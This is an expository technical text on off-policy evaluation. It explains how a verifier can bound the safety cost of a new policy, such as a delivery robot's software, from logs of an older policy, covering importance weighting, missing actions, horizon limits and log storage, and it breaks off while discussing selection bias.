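The delivery company wants to know whether its new software is safe before running it near pedestrians, but its only data are 40,000 rounds logged under last year's software. Judging one policy from another policy's records is called off-policy evaluation. The verifier can use the logged rounds in place of new ones if it corrects for how often each kind of round would have occurred under the new software.

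### Weighting whole runs

Let μ be the logging policy and π the policy under judgement. The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of its starting situation, of each action, and of each change in the surroundings that follows. The surroundings respond to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so those factors cancel when the verifier divides the run's probability under π by its probability under μ. Only the action probabilities remain, and their ratio is the importance weight:

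w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)].

If μ could have produced every run that π could, the average weighted cost of logged runs equals the expected cost of the new policy:

E_μ[w(τ)C(τ)] = Σ P_μ(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ)] × C(τ) = Σ P_π(τ)C(τ) = J_c(π).

This method is called importance sampling. It needs no model of how pedestrians behave.

Suppose the robot passes two junctions in each round, and at each one it either brakes or swerves. Every swerve puts it too close to people for two seconds. The old software brakes with probability 3/4 and the new software with probability 1/2. A brake then has a weight of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and a swerve has a weight of (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. In 16 logged rounds that match the old probabilities exactly, the calculation is:

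| Actions | Rounds | Cost of each | Weight of each | Rounds × weight × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake, brake | 9 | 0 | 4/9 | 0 |
| brake, swerve | 3 | 2 | 4/3 | 8 |
| swerve, brake | 3 | 2 | 4/3 | 8 |
| swerve, swerve | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The unweighted average cost is 1 second, which is correct for the old software. The weighted total is 32 seconds, so the estimate for the new software is 32/16 = 2 seconds. This is also correct, because the new software swerves once per round on average.

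Half of this estimate comes from a single round, the one double swerve. A log of 16 rounds has a 36% chance of containing no double swerves. If that round had been a tenth double brake, the estimate would fall to 1. With two double swerves and eight double brakes, it would rise to 3. The method is right on average, but even in this mild case it takes about seven times as many logged rounds to match the precision of fresh ones.

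*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the weights for twelve logged runs of an engine-replacement problem. At each of four decisions, the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability, while the judged policy was deterministic. A run's weight therefore doubled each time its action matched the judged policy's choice and became zero at any mismatch. Only one run matched all four times. Its weight was 16, and it alone determined the estimate, which was 2.97 against a true value of 2.05.

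The verifier must also know the probability with which the logging policy chose each action. Software that always takes its top-rated action gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0, so its records can only be used to evaluate policies that choose the same actions. The log should also include everything that influenced the choice. If a remote operator took over whenever children were near and the log left out the children, weighting the data would not separate the effect of the action from the effect of the children's presence.

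A trial can avoid both problems by choosing actions at random. In HeartSteps, a mobile-health trial that Rawat describes, a phone app sent activity suggestions with probability 0.6 at up to five moments a day for 42 days. Researchers later used records from 37 participants to compare policies that nobody had run. Sending suggestions only at home or work seemed better than sending none, but the comparison was inconclusive because the 95% interval for the difference in log steps, −0.016 to 0.402, included zero.

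### Per-decision and self-normalised weights

Per-decision importance sampling multiplies the cost of each step only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect earlier costs. In the example, a double swerve contributes 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 instead of 16, and a swerve followed by a brake contributes 4 instead of 8/3. The average is still exactly 2, but the spread is smaller, so the verifier needs just under five times as many logged rounds as fresh ones instead of seven.

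Weighted importance sampling divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. All importance sampling uses weights, so "self-normalised" is a clearer name. This version is closer to the true value both when the 16 rounds contain no double swerve, where it gives 1.29 instead of 1, and when they contain two, where it gives 2.45 instead of 3.

This method is, however, biased towards the logging policy. With a single logged run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's cost, which averages 1 in the example instead of 2. The bias disappears as the log grows, but in small samples a new policy that is more dangerous than the old one will look too safe. *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (2016) adds that the bias makes the method incompatible with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs an average of independent values centred on the true cost.

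### Fitted models and doubly robust estimates

In the direct method, the verifier fits a model to the log that predicts the cost of each action in each situation. The verifier then uses this model, rather than weights, to calculate the new policy's expected cost. In the example, the logged cost is 2 seconds for swerving and 0 for braking, so a policy that swerves half the time at each of the two junctions has an expected cost of 1 + 1 = 2 seconds.

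Errors in the model carry over into the estimate. Suppose the robot leaves its first swerve too fast, so that a second swerve in the same round has a cost of 6 seconds. The new policy's true cost is now 3 seconds. A model that ignores speed averages the four logged swerves at the second junction, three with a cost of 2 seconds and one with a cost of 6, and predicts 3 seconds for each. It therefore estimates the new policy's cost as 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.5 seconds. More data would make the estimate more stable but would not bring it closer to 3.

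A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model makes on logged runs. For a single decision, each logged run contributes

q̂(s, π) + w × [C − q̂(s, a)],

where q̂(s, a) is the predicted cost of the logged action and q̂(s, π) is the average prediction over the actions π would take. With several decisions, the verifier applies the correction at each step, working backwards from the last. On the 16 rounds, this raises the faulty model's 2.5 to the correct 3. The contributions of single runs also vary much less than under whole-run weighting, with a standard deviation of 3.0 instead of 7.6.

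The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the model is correct. The model has to be fitted to different runs from the ones it corrects, or its errors will look too small.

Rawat compared the methods in a simulation of home visits to families, with 2,000 logged runs of 16 steps and 500 repetitions:

| Method | Typical error | Main source of error |
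|---|---|---|
| Direct, with a correct model | 0.11 | bias if the model is wrong |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | large weights |
| Self-normalised, per decision | 0.46 | large weights, with a small bias |
| Per decision | 0.60 | large weights |
| Whole run | 1.56 | very large weights |

The ranking favours the direct method, but only the first column of numbers supports that choice. When Rawat gave the methods a wrong model and 500 runs, the direct estimate was too high by 0.38 on average, while the doubly robust estimate showed no detectable bias. The direct method still had a smaller typical error, 0.41 against 0.78, which may be reason enough to choose it for someone who wants a good guess. But a verifier needs a bound with a known error level, and an interval that treats the model as correct doesn't account for systematic error in the model.

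Wrong logging probabilities cause larger errors. With them, the per-decision estimate was off by 79 on average. The doubly robust estimate stayed roughly centred on the true value as long as its model was right, but its typical error grew to 6.4.

### From an estimate to a bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned weighted returns into a guaranteed lower bound. Earlier methods for multi-step problems gave estimates with no measure of confidence. Simply putting the weighted returns into a standard bound for averages failed because the weights had an enormous range.

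Their test case was mountain car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They recorded 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps under a mediocre policy and judged a policy adjusted in the direction of improvement. Returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A run's weight could in principle reach 10^9.4, about 2.5 billion, although the largest weighted return in the data was only about 316. The average was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were:

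| Method | Lower bound on return |
|---|---|
| Their truncated bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson's bound, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since no return can be below 0, the last two bounds give no information about the policy. Both correspond to a maximum weight of about 1.5 billion, somewhat less than the stated 10^9.4.

The truncated bound caps every weighted return, here at about 100. A lower bound stays valid when high values are capped, and the cap keeps values in the billions out of the formula.

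Thomas and colleagues also tried a harder problem, a simulator of website visitors built from a large company's data. Visitors rarely clicked on advertisements. The old policy got 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. The lower bound on the new policy's rate was 0.077 with 2 million logged visitors, just enough to show an improvement, and 0.0803 with 5 million.

Bounds based on betting have since replaced the 2015 formula as the better starting point, at least for problems with one decision per run. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, and Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, apply the betting game to weighted outcomes. To test whether the true value exceeds m, the bettor's capital is multiplied after each run by

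1 + λ(wR − m),

where R is the reward and the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/m. A weighted reward is never negative, so the bettor can never go into debt, and a huge weight only makes the bettor richer. The verifier therefore doesn't have to know the largest possible weight or set aside data to choose a cap.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the gain with a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand within a small high-risk group. Almost all the weights for treated patients are 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000. Some bounds scale with that maximum however rare the group is, whereas theirs adapts to the spread in the data. Their bound can also use a reward predictor, as in a doubly robust estimate, which narrows it in large samples but may widen it in small ones.

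The same bets work for longer runs if w is the weight of the whole run, though the products can become very large. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) builds on the one-decision bounds to find the best of several policies. For multi-step problems, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls high-confidence evaluation "relatively underdeveloped" and proposes estimating the uncertainty by simulating runs from a fitted model.

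Other researchers accept approximate bounds to get tighter ones. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) applied the bootstrap to three estimators on a short version of mountain car. The lower bound from self-normalised weights never showed that a learned policy had overtaken the logging policy, even when it had. Bounds from a fitted model and from a doubly robust estimator did show this, in one case by the fourth round of training. Radi and colleagues conclude that such methods are safe enough for deciding when to deploy, but acknowledge that the error rate may exceed δ. Their curves, averaged over 40 repetitions, show that the bounds can be used to identify a good policy, but not how often a bad one would pass.

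### When the log lacks an action

Everything so far assumes that the logging policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. If the new software sometimes uses the courtyard that the old one always avoided, no weight, however large, can make up for the missing rounds. The weighted average then covers only the runs that μ could have produced:

E_μ[wC] = J_c(π) − Σ P_π(τ)C(τ), summed over the runs that π can produce and μ cannot.

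Costs are never negative, so neither is the missing sum. The weighted cost is therefore at most the true cost, and usually less. *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models, derives the same expression for return.

This gives the two verdicts very different standing:

- If a lower bound on the weighted cost is above the limit b, the true cost is above b too. The rejection is valid whatever happens in the courtyard.
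- If an upper bound on the weighted cost is below b, the true cost may still be anywhere above it. The acceptance has no support.

If a policy chooses an action in every round that doesn't appear in the log, every logged run gets a weight of zero. The policy's estimated cost is then exactly zero, so it passes the safety test whatever the cost limit is.

For return, Thomas and colleagues prove in an appendix that missing actions make the weighted average an underestimate, so their lower bound stays valid. The proof relies on their scaling returns to start at 0. If a robot's return can be negative, leaving out runs with negative returns raises the average. The verifier must first subtract the lowest possible return A from every return R, bound the weighted average of R − A from below, and add A back.

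### Charging the missing runs at the maximum cost

A similar change of variable repairs the upper bound on cost. Let B be the largest possible cost of a run. Instead of weighting the cost C, the verifier weights the unused part of the maximum, B − C, which is never negative. Missing runs make its weighted average too low, so a lower bound L′ on that average is also a lower bound on B − J_c(π). Rearranging gives an upper bound on cost:

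U = B − L′.

To see what this does to the courtyard, let m be the share of the new policy's runs that the log could never contain. The weighted average of B − C equals (1 − m)B minus the cost of the covered runs. Subtracting it from B leaves

cost of the covered runs + m × B.

The formula charges every missing run at the maximum cost. The verifier doesn't have to identify those runs or calculate m.

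Waudby-Smith and colleagues, who trace the use of this trick in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues, call it the "mirroring trick". They use it to get an upper bound from a method for lower bounds, and assume that no actions are missing. The protection against missing actions comes from the same algebra.

Suppose the new software takes the courtyard in 10% of rounds and otherwise behaves exactly like the old. Each logged round then has a weight of 0.9. If all 1,000 logged rounds cost 15, the weighted cost is 13.5 per round, and the full-stake betting bounds at δ = 0.05 are:

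| Largest possible cost | Upper bound from weighting C | Upper bound from weighting B − C | Range the true cost could lie in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.7 | 23.7 | 13.5 to 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 116.2 | 13.5 to 113.5 |

With a limit of 25, the unrepaired bound certifies the robot in both rows, which would be a serious mistake in the second row if the courtyard were full of children. The repaired bound certifies the robot only in the first row, where a safe shutdown might cap the cost of any round at 100. In the second row the result is inconclusive, and a million more logged rounds would lower the bound only from 116.2 to about 113.5.

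The verifier can still reject a policy with the same gap in the log, because missing actions can only lower the weighted cost. If each logged round had cost 30, the weighted cost would be 27 and its lower bound 26.9, so the robot would be over the limit even if the courtyard were perfectly safe. If each had cost 27, the weighted cost would be only 24.3, and the verifier could not reject the policy even if its true cost were over the limit.

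The repair also works for actions that the old software could have taken but almost never did. If it entered the courtyard once in a million rounds, the log would formally cover every action, but 40,000 rounds would have only a 4% chance of including a visit. Weighting B − C treats a log without a visit much as if the action were missing, so the verifier doesn't need to find out whether the old software could have entered the courtyard.

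Several of the methods above lose this protection:

- Self-normalised weights give an estimate of 15 in the example, because they assume that courtyard rounds cost the same as the others.
- The direct method uses whatever cost its model predicts for a place it has never seen, and the doubly robust estimate has no logged errors there with which to correct it. A doubly robust bound keeps the protection only if the model predicts the maximum cost for every unlogged action.
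- Karampatziakis and colleagues tighten their bound by also betting on the fact that weights average 1. In the example they average 0.9, so the bettor can get rich from that discrepancy alone, and the procedure may rule out the true value.

If the average weight is clearly below 1 in a large log, the log is probably missing some of the new policy's behaviour.

### Alternatives to the worst case

Without further assumptions, a verifier can do no better than assign the maximum. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), on audits based on operational logs, makes the same point about situations and actions that the logs never contain. A tighter bound requires knowledge from another source.

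In the second row of the example, the covered runs contribute 13.5 of the 25 allowed, which leaves 11.5. Sampling error aside, the robot is within its limit if courtyard rounds average no more than 11.5/0.1 = 115. If the report gives this number, a safety engineer who knows the courtyard can judge whether the average there is plausibly that low.

In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) make such judgements systematic for single decisions. They start from the same worst-case bounds, known in statistics as Manski bounds, and then assume that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. If a logged alley costs 20 per round and the courtyard is close enough to differ by at most 30, the courtyard costs at most 50, and the robot's overall cost is at most 13.5 + 5 = 18.5. Khan and colleagues recommend varying L to see how the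 conclusion changes. The method also depends on a good measure of distance, because a courtyard and an alley may look alike on a map but differ completely at the end of the school day.

The designer can also change the policy. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) considers forbidding every action that the logging policy never takes, which makes the weighted estimate valid again. The robot then can't use the courtyard even if it is the best route, and its computer has to run the old software at every step to determine which actions are allowed. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that such methods evaluate a different policy from the original one. A certificate obtained this way covers only the restricted policy.

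If several older versions of the software have logged data, one log may fill the gaps in another. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) explains that, with suitable weights, the logging policies only need to cover the new policy's actions collectively.

### Three tests of a recommender

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) measured how such tests behave when some actions are missing from the logged data. The researchers built a simulated film recommender from real ratings, with 800 films that the logging policy could recommend and 200 that it never did. Two learning methods each produced 210 new policies. The researchers then used 50,000 logged recommendations to test whether each policy earned more reward than the logging policy.

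Their error labels need care. The stated null hypothesis is that the new policy is only as good as the old one, so a Type I error should mean accepting a policy that is no better. Their discussion mostly uses the terms the other way round, and describes a Type II rate of 100% as a failure to detect any unsafe policy. The direct method shows which reading fits the numbers. Its model overrated the untried films, so it should accept too many policies and reject few good ones. Its Type II rate was 100% and its Type I rate at most 3.7%, so Type II has to mean false acceptance. Translated accordingly, the results are:

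| Test | Bad policies accepted, first learning method | Good policies turned away, first method | Bad policies accepted, second method | Good policies turned away, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.7% |
| Doubly robust | 72.3% | 18.9% | 46.8% | 20.9% |
| Importance-weighted | 9.6% | 78.0% | 31.9% | 41.7% |

"Turned away" is weaker than false rejection, because these tests had no inconclusive verdict.

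The direct test accepted every bad policy, so it was useless as a safeguard. The doubly robust test had to rely on the same model for the 200 untried films, so it retained much of that model's overestimation. The importance-weighted test counted those films as earning nothing, so it rejected many good policies. It still accepted up to a third of the bad ones because its estimates were noisy and, like the other two tests, it compared plain estimates without a confidence bound.

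Kiyohara and colleagues also trained policies under the requirement that the 2015 lower bound exceed 95% of the logging policy's reward. None of the 210 resulting policies fell below that threshold, a far better result than any of the three tests achieved. However, the stated error level does not strictly apply, because the training process used the same held-out data throughout. The drawback was that the policies tended to avoid untried actions. In a second experiment, on labelling Wikipedia articles, they chose untried labels 9.1% of the time when the logging policy was poor and only 1.1% when it was nearly optimal.

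The importance-weighted test was cautious here because it measured reward. If the researchers had tested a limit on harm, such as the share of users shown a film that distresses them, the same weights would have counted all 200 untried films as harmless. To stay cautious, they would have had to apply the weights to the users who were not distressed.

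## How coverage and horizon limit what logs can certify

A log can contain every action a new policy would take and still contain almost none of its runs. The problem grows with the horizon H, the number of decisions in a run, and in some cases no method of analysis can overcome it.

### Single steps and whole runs

Suppose the delivery robot passes 20 junctions in each round and turns left or right at each one. The old software tossed a fair coin at every junction, and the new software always turns left. About half of the 40,000 logged rounds contain a left turn at any given junction, so every action of the new software is common in the log. But a logged round matches the new software only if the coin came up left at all 20 junctions. The importance weight doubles with each matching turn, so a matching round has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Only about one round in a million matches, and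 the whole log has a 4% chance of containing at least one.

Theorists usually measure coverage for single pairs of situation and action. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that a run of the judged policy π is in situation s at step h and takes action a there, and let d_h^μ(s, a) be the same probability for the logging policy μ. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C = max over h, s and a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a).

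In the example, C is 2 if the situation consists only of the junction number, although the weight of a whole run is over a million.

If the cost of a turn depends only on the junction and the direction, the small number is the relevant one, because the verifier can average the cost of about 20,000 left turns at each junction and add up the 20 averages. But if the robot goes faster after every left turn, most of the logged left turns at the last junction happened at lower speeds than the new software would reach. The description of the situation must then include speed, which raises C to 1,048,576. A reported coverage figure is therefore of little use until the verifier knows what the description includes.

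When there are few possible situations and the log records them fully, C determines how much data the verifier needs. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with two imaginary worlds that differ only in the reward at the worst-covered situation. The two worlds produce identical records until the log contains a visit to that situation. If the new software takes a certain alley in 10% of rounds and the old software took it in 0.1%, then C is 100, and the verifier needs 1,000 logged rounds on average to see one visit.

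Adding up costs junction by junction also requires a log with the cost of each step. Many logs contain only one label per run, such as whether it was free of violations. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning a good policy from such labels can take on the order of 2^H runs, even when C is at most 2. With 20 steps, their bound is at least 262,144 runs to come within 1/8 of the best achievable success rate. If the label is instead the run's total reward, the number of runs needed grows only as H⁴, compared with H³ when the log has every step's reward. These results are about learning a policy, but a verifier judging the left-turning software would face the same difficulty, because a label for the whole round doesn't identify which turn failed. A company that may later want to certify new software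 should therefore store the cost of each step.

### When the logging policy has memory

The log may also leave out part of the situation. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a log that meets several standard coverage conditions but is almost useless for judging a particular policy.

An agent moves along a road with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue, pass through an upper gate that puts it in lane 0, or pass through a lower gate that puts it in lane 1. Two candidate models of this road differ only in where the agent lands if it continues at the first step, which is lane 0 under M₀ and lane 1 under M₁. At later steps, continuing keeps it in its lane. At the end it gets a 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.

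The judged policy always continues, so it gets a 1 in 25% of runs under M₀ and 75% under M₁. If a 1 means a violation and the limit is 50%, the policy is safe in one model and unsafe in the other. The logging policy remembers its last gate and tends to repeat it:

| Logging policy's past | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| No gate so far | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
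| Last gate was upper | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Last gate was lower | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Jajoo proves that this log satisfies three kinds of condition, with constants that stay the same however long the road is:

- The logging policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6, which gives an action-coverage constant of 6.
- From the second step on, each lane contains the agent in at least a third of logged runs, for a constant of 3.
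- Later events in the log depend on the current lane. In M₀, for example, the next action is the lower gate with probability 2/3 from lane 1 and 1/6 from lane 0. The constant for this condition is 35/9, or 9 if the two lanes are weighted by how often the agent is in them.

The models still look alike in the log because any gate erases the only difference between them. Once the agent has passed a gate, the last gate determines its lane in both models, and everything in the log then has the same probability under each. Only runs without a gate carry information, and their share is

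p_H = 1/3 × (2/3)^(H−2).

The judged policy follows this rare route every time. To identify the right model with 90% probability, a verifier needs:

| Steps in a run (H) | Share of logged runs without a gate | Logged runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8% | 43 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 219 |
| 12 | 0.58% | 1,110 |
| 16 | 0.11% | 5,618 |
| 20 | 0.023% | 28,441 |
| 24 | 0.0045% | 143,982 |

Each row averages about 6.4 informative runs. Every fresh run of the judged policy is informative, so seven are enough at any horizon. Jajoo also simulated 512 datasets at each horizon, and the best possible method chose the wrong model in 8.6% to 10.2% of them, close to the predicted 10%.

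In general, the number of logged runs needed is of order (3/2)^H × log(1/δ). No method can do better, even with complete knowledge of both candidate models and unlimited computing time. Jajoo checked the main proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

The logging policy's memory makes the log look good, but the runs would be uninformative even without it, because a policy that chose at random would also pass through gates. Since the logging policy tends to repeat its last gate, its actions are correlated with the lane, which satisfies the third condition. Without memory, its actions would be unrelated to the lane, and the constant for that condition would grow exponentially with H, which would warn the verifier. Adding the memory to the description of the situation gives the same warning. The judged policy is then always in the situation "no gate so far" and the logging policy almost never is,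 so the coverage ratio is 22,445 after 24 steps.

The delivery company could face a similar problem. Suppose the robot's camera may slip as it leaves the depot, and the old software usually recalibrated it several times a round, but the new software never does. Only the few logged rounds without a recalibration could then show whether the new software is safe. Jajoo's example rules out any general guarantee that rests only on these coverage conditions, but it was built as a worst case, so it doesn't imply that typical logs are this uninformative.

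### What makes the problem easier

In the lane example, four runs would be enough for 90% reliability if the log also showed the lane at the second step. More generally, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially if the logging policy has no memory and there are few situations, all of which the log records. The amount then depends on C rather than on the product of ratios over a run.

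Robots with cameras are rarely in this position, because no two images are the same. The verifier has to generalise from similar situations, usually by assuming that the policy's value function, which gives the expected return from each situation and action, belongs to a known set. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this assumption isn't enough, even if the set contains the value function of every policy. With C at most 16 and only two functions in the set, the amount of data needed to find a good policy still grew at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations. They say the argument also applies to judging a given policy. But their data consisted of separate steps, some from situations that no policy could reach, so complete runs might have helped.

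Jia and colleagues showed that complete runs from a memoryless logging policy do not help in the worst case. In their construction, two kinds of situation have the same value but lead to different places. Each situation appears at most once in the log, so the verifier can't tell the two kinds apart and has to pool them. The judged policy actually leaves the pool by the third step. But most of the records are of the kind that stays in the pool, so with 20 steps the policy appears to stay with a probability of at least 86% at each step. The log contains few visits to the pool at later steps, so correcting this error takes exponentially many runs, even though C grows only as H³.

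A stronger assumption restores slower growth. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that the value function of every memoryless policy is a weighted sum of d known features. They also need complete runs, a known memoryless logging policy, and a coverage coefficient C₀ that holds for all policies, not just the judged one. An estimate accurate to within ε then takes a number of runs of order

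C₀⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε².

For long horizons, a data requirement that grows with H⁷, where H is the number of steps, is much better than one that grows exponentially, but it doesn't make ordinary logs sufficient. With 20 steps, H⁷ is 1.28 billion before any other factors, while 2²⁰ is about a million. Ignoring constants, 2^H overtakes H⁷ only from 37 steps.

| Setting | How the required data can grow |
|---|---|
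| Few situations, all recorded | with C |
| Many situations, known set of value functions, separate steps (Foster and colleagues) | with the number of situations |
| Many situations, known set containing the judged policy's value function, complete runs (Jia and colleagues) | exponentially with H |
| Many situations, linear value functions for all policies, complete runs (Tkachuk and colleagues) | as H⁷ |
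| Hidden situations, logging policy with memory (Jajoo) | as (3/2)^H |

### Information lost in storage

Even with a single decision per run, a company can lose most of a log's value by storing the wrong summary. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study this for decisions such as which language model should answer a request. The client wants the p-th quantile of cost to stay within a budget τ, so at most a share u = 1 − p of requests may cost more than τ. For a 99th-percentile limit, p = 0.99 and u = 0.01. The other symbols are:

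- W, the largest importance weight
- K, the number of candidate policies, fixed in advance, from which the verifier chooses one using the same log
- γ, the distance between u and the safe policy's actual share of over-budget requests
- δ, the error level for false acceptance

The test case is a family of problems with rare actions. The logging policy takes each of K actions with probability 1/W and a filler action otherwise. Candidate j always takes action j, so a logged request has weight W for that candidate if the logging policy took action j and 0 otherwise. Either all K actions go over budget at the rate u + γ, or exactly one has the lower rate u − γ and is safe. The verifier has to find and certify the safe action if there is one.

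With the full log, the number of logged requests needed is of order

W · u · log(K/δ) / γ².

Now suppose the company keeps only success indicators. For each request and candidate, these record the weight if the cost was within budget and 0 otherwise. The number needed is then of order

W · p · log(K/δ) / γ².

Bourigault and Bourigault prove that on this family no procedure can improve on either order by more than a constant factor. For a 99th-percentile limit with W = K = 2, γ = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 3.69. The full log gives 2 × 0.01 × 3.69 / 0.000025, or about 2,950, and the success indicators give about 292,000, which is larger by a factor of p/u = 99.

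With 10,000 logged requests, each of the two actions occurs about 5,000 times, give or take 50. The verifier can't tell which action caused an over-budget request, because the success indicator is then 0 for both candidates. It therefore can't use the over-budget counts, which would be easy to tell apart at about 25 for a safe action and 75 for an unsafe one. It can only use the number of successes, about 4,975 for a safe action and 4,925 for an unsafe one. That difference of 50 is no larger than the ordinary variation in how often the logging policy took the action.

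The repair is to store two more totals for each candidate, the sum of its weights and the sum of its squared weights. Subtracting the corresponding totals for successes leaves the totals for over-budget requests. Suppose a log of 20,000 requests contains action 1 exactly 10,000 times, 50 of them over budget:

| | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 20,000 | 40,000 |
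| Successes | 19,900 | 39,800 |
| Over budget, by subtraction | 100 | 200 |

The estimated share of requests over budget is 100/20,000 = 0.5%. Maurer and Pontil's bound, with δ divided between the two candidates, gives an upper limit of 0.81%, so the policy passes. Applied to the successes alone, the same formula gives a lower limit of 97.3% for requests within budget, so up to 2.7% could be over it. By storing two more numbers per candidate, the company can accept the policy instead of rejecting it.

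In simulations of this two-action case, the best test using only success indicators needed about 421,000 requests for a 90% chance of finding and certifying the safe action. The best test that also used the action counts needed 6,800, and the recovered Maurer–Pontil bound needed 15,600. The ratio of requests needed by the two best tests was 62 rather than 99, because the theory determines the ratio only up to a constant factor. At the 99.5th percentile, the ratio was 124.

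Bourigault and Bourigault then used RouterBench, a public table of the answer quality and dollar cost of five language models on 36,481 prompts. The policies were 32 routers, which choose a model for each prompt. When the logging policy chose the five models with equal probability, a 90% chance of certification required:

| Limit on cost | Recovered bound | Same type of bound on successes |
|---|---|---|
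| 90th percentile | 1,000 prompts | 7,300 |
| 95th percentile | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 99th percentile | 8,600 | not reached with 300,000 |

With 3,640 logged prompts and the 95th-percentile limit, the recovered bound certified a router every time, with an average answer quality of 0.607. The success-based bound almost never certified one, so the system fell back on a small model with a quality of 0.305. The advantage was smaller, at 8,600 prompts against 13,700, when the logging policy mostly used that small model and explored only 20% of the time.

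These logs were random draws from one fixed table, so the certificates apply only to the prompts in it. A separate test on mathematics problems used fresh answers, of which at most 10% could exceed 2,161 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Using 9,800 logged problems, the upper limit on the chosen router's share of overlong answers, calculated with a betting bound, was 9.7%. On 2,000 new problems, 102 answers (5.1%) were too long. None of these experiments shows how often companies discard the information about failures.

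When cost is 0 or 1, weighting successes is the same as weighting B − C, so the recovered bound lacks the protection against missing actions that weighting B − C provides. Bourigault and Bourigault assume that no actions are missing. Without that assumption, a verifier who knows both policies' probabilities can estimate the missing share and add an upper bound on it to the result, which uses part of δ.

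### Checks before the analysis

Four checks take only a few minutes and need the weights but not the costs.

- **Largest weight.** Multiply the largest ratio at each step over the whole run. If weights are either 0 or W, only about one logged run in W is useful. With 40,000 runs, a 2% limit and δ = 0.05, the range term of Maurer and Pontil's bound is already above the limit when W exceeds about 93.
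- **Average weight.** It should be within about two standard errors of 1, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the weights divided by √n. An average clearly below 1 suggests missing actions. The expected average can never exceed 1, so one clearly above it suggests wrong logging probabilities.
- **Effective sample size.** Divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The earlier log of 16 rounds at two junctions has an effective size of 9. This can be too optimistic. Estimating cost from that log took about seven times as many rounds as fresh testing, because the costly rounds had the largest weights.
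- **Share of actions never logged.** For each logged situation, add up the new policy's probabilities of actions that the logging policy could not take, and average the results. In longer runs, multiply each step's sum by the weight accumulated before that step, and add the steps together. If the limit is on the violation rate and the share exceeds it, the log alone can't support a certificate. It is safest to count actions that the logging policy takes less than once in n runs as never logged.

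No single check is enough, as three of the examples show:

| | Courtyard missing, 1,000 rounds | Twenty junctions, 40,000 rounds | Jajoo's lanes with 24 steps, 40,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.9 | 1,048,576 | 22,445 |
| Average weight | 0.9 | 0 in 96% of logs | 0, 0.56 or 1.12 in most logs |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 0 in 96% of logs | about 2 |
| Share never logged | 10% | 0% | 0% |

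The courtyard log has a perfect effective sample size because all its weights are equal, but it is missing a tenth of the new policy's behaviour. The other two logs contain every action but almost no matching runs. The verifier may still be able to add up costs step by step for the junctions, provided the log records everything that affects those costs, including speed. It can't do this for the lanes, because that log doesn't record which lane the agent is in.

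Abandoning a log after a bad check can't increase the chance of false acceptance, since it only removes possible acceptances.

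## Certifying a policy that was chosen by search

The error levels given so far apply to a policy that the verifier could have named before seeing the data. But a company often produces many candidates, keeps the one with the best record, and asks for a certificate based on that same record. The bound can then fail with probability far above δ.

### Why the best-looking candidate misleads

Suppose 100 candidate policies all sit at the limit, just far enough above it that accepting any of them is a mistake. The verifier tests each one on its own runs at δ = 5%. All 100 tests avoid a false acceptance only with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, so the chance of at least one is

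1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

The company then submits whichever policy passed. Even five candidates, such as five networks trained from different random starting points, give a 23% chance.

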